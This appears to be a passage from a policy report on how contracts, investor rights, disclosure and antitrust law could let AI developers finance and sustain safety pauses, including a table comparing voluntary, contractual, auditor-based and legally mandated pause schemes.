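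The company could also negotiate a right to sublet its chips. To keep rivals from training dangerous models on them, the contract could restrict tenants to other work, such as running existing models or scientific computing, though this would lower the rent the company receives.

If the market price of computing falls, a company could abuse any of these rights by declaring a pause, cutting its expensive contract and renting cheaper chips elsewhere. The supplier can prevent this by barring the company from new rentals while the reduction lasts, and by requiring the same outside confirmation that the investor does.

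### Votes that can't reverse a pause

Investors often negotiate a right to approve large decisions, such as a new budget or the sale of the company. A pause could trigger one of these rights by accident if it forced the company to change its budget. The contract should exclude qualifying pauses from every approval right and bar investors from dismissing the chief executive over a target missed because of such a pause. A director who works for an investor should also have no vote on when a pause ends.

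Some founders have sought much wider powers. Mira Murati, a former senior executive at OpenAI, reportedly obtained a deciding vote on the board of her company, Thinking Machines Lab, and its founding team reportedly obtained shares with 100 times the normal votes. Okike, quoted in Fortune (2025), expected most investors to refuse such a deal because it "invalidates the core function of the board". A founder with that much power can stop investors from overriding a pause, but can also block a pause that everyone else on the board wants.

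Public pension funds also dislike such arrangements. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), writing for funds with more than $1 trillion in *Letter to SpaceX re*, objected to Elon Musk's voting control, limits on shareholders' lawsuits and Musk's veto over his own removal, the Miami Herald reported.

New York City Comptroller Mark Levine also urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. In November he warned the company again, this time about weaker shareholder rights, as Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reported. His warnings suggest that an investor can want slower AI development and still object to losing its vote.

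Such investors would be easier to persuade if they had to give up only their say over pauses. OpenAI comes close to this arrangement. The four members of its Safety and Security Committee can block a release, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, while other decisions stay with the company.

Investors also need a way to enforce these limits. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. Hardly any investor could meet that test alone. A lower threshold would make the Trust's powers easier to defend, but it would also let more shareholders use lawsuits to harass the company.

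### Telling shareholders in advance

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. But by Nolan's count, the risk warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, so investors could easily miss this one. A company could instead list on a single page which pauses are possible, who can order them, how long its reserve would last and which payments would stop.

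Shareholders selling at the listing may object because plain warnings could lower the share price. A company could also abuse a vague warning by blaming any late product on safety, so it should promise to say, after each pause, whether the evaluator confirmed the danger.

Disclosure may not stop the share price from falling when a company pauses, because investors who ignored the warning will still be surprised. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while Anthropic's value kept rising. On a prediction market, the estimated chance that Anthropic would ever pause under its policy fell from about a third to 2% by June 2026.

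### When every company pauses

A pause that applies to every developer is easier to finance, because rivals can't use it to win customers. Investors also have less reason to suspect a trick, since Larkfield can't call an industry-wide pause just because its own sales are weak.

Renegotiation should also be easier if both companies have to stop. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could extend both sets of deadlines without giving either company an advantage.

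Computing contracts would be harder to fix. Paused companies would find few renters for their chips, so the right to defer deliveries would be worth more to them than the right to resell capacity. A supplier that could let one customer pay late might fail if all of them did, and suppliers might need public loans to get through a long pause.

### What antitrust law allows

American companies that agree with each other to pause may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

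Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this law to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer stops work on it and on similar models. The others are notified and do the same until adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on what binds them:

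| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have agreed nothing |
| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract with one another | High, because it limits what they all produce |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor and pauses if any company's model fails | Uncertain; objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason |
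| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None for obeying |

The agreement and the shared auditor also create a new way to cheat, because a developer that was falling behind could fail a test on purpose to make its rivals pause.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, the law can also limit what they owe in a lost lawsuit to actual damages instead of triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their products, so it may not protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, limited in time, open to review and clearly linked to a safety risk.

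Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned agreement. A favourable answer would help, but customers or competitors could still sue. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less official guidance.

Under these rules, an investor with stakes in two rivals can probably offer each the same safety exception, as long as each company's relief depends on its own model's test results. If the clause rewarded Larkfield for pausing whenever its rival did, it would look much more like the shared-auditor scheme, and the investor might be accused of organizing an agreement between the two companies. A clause that covers government-ordered pauses avoids that problem, and investors can include one now, before any law requires a pause.
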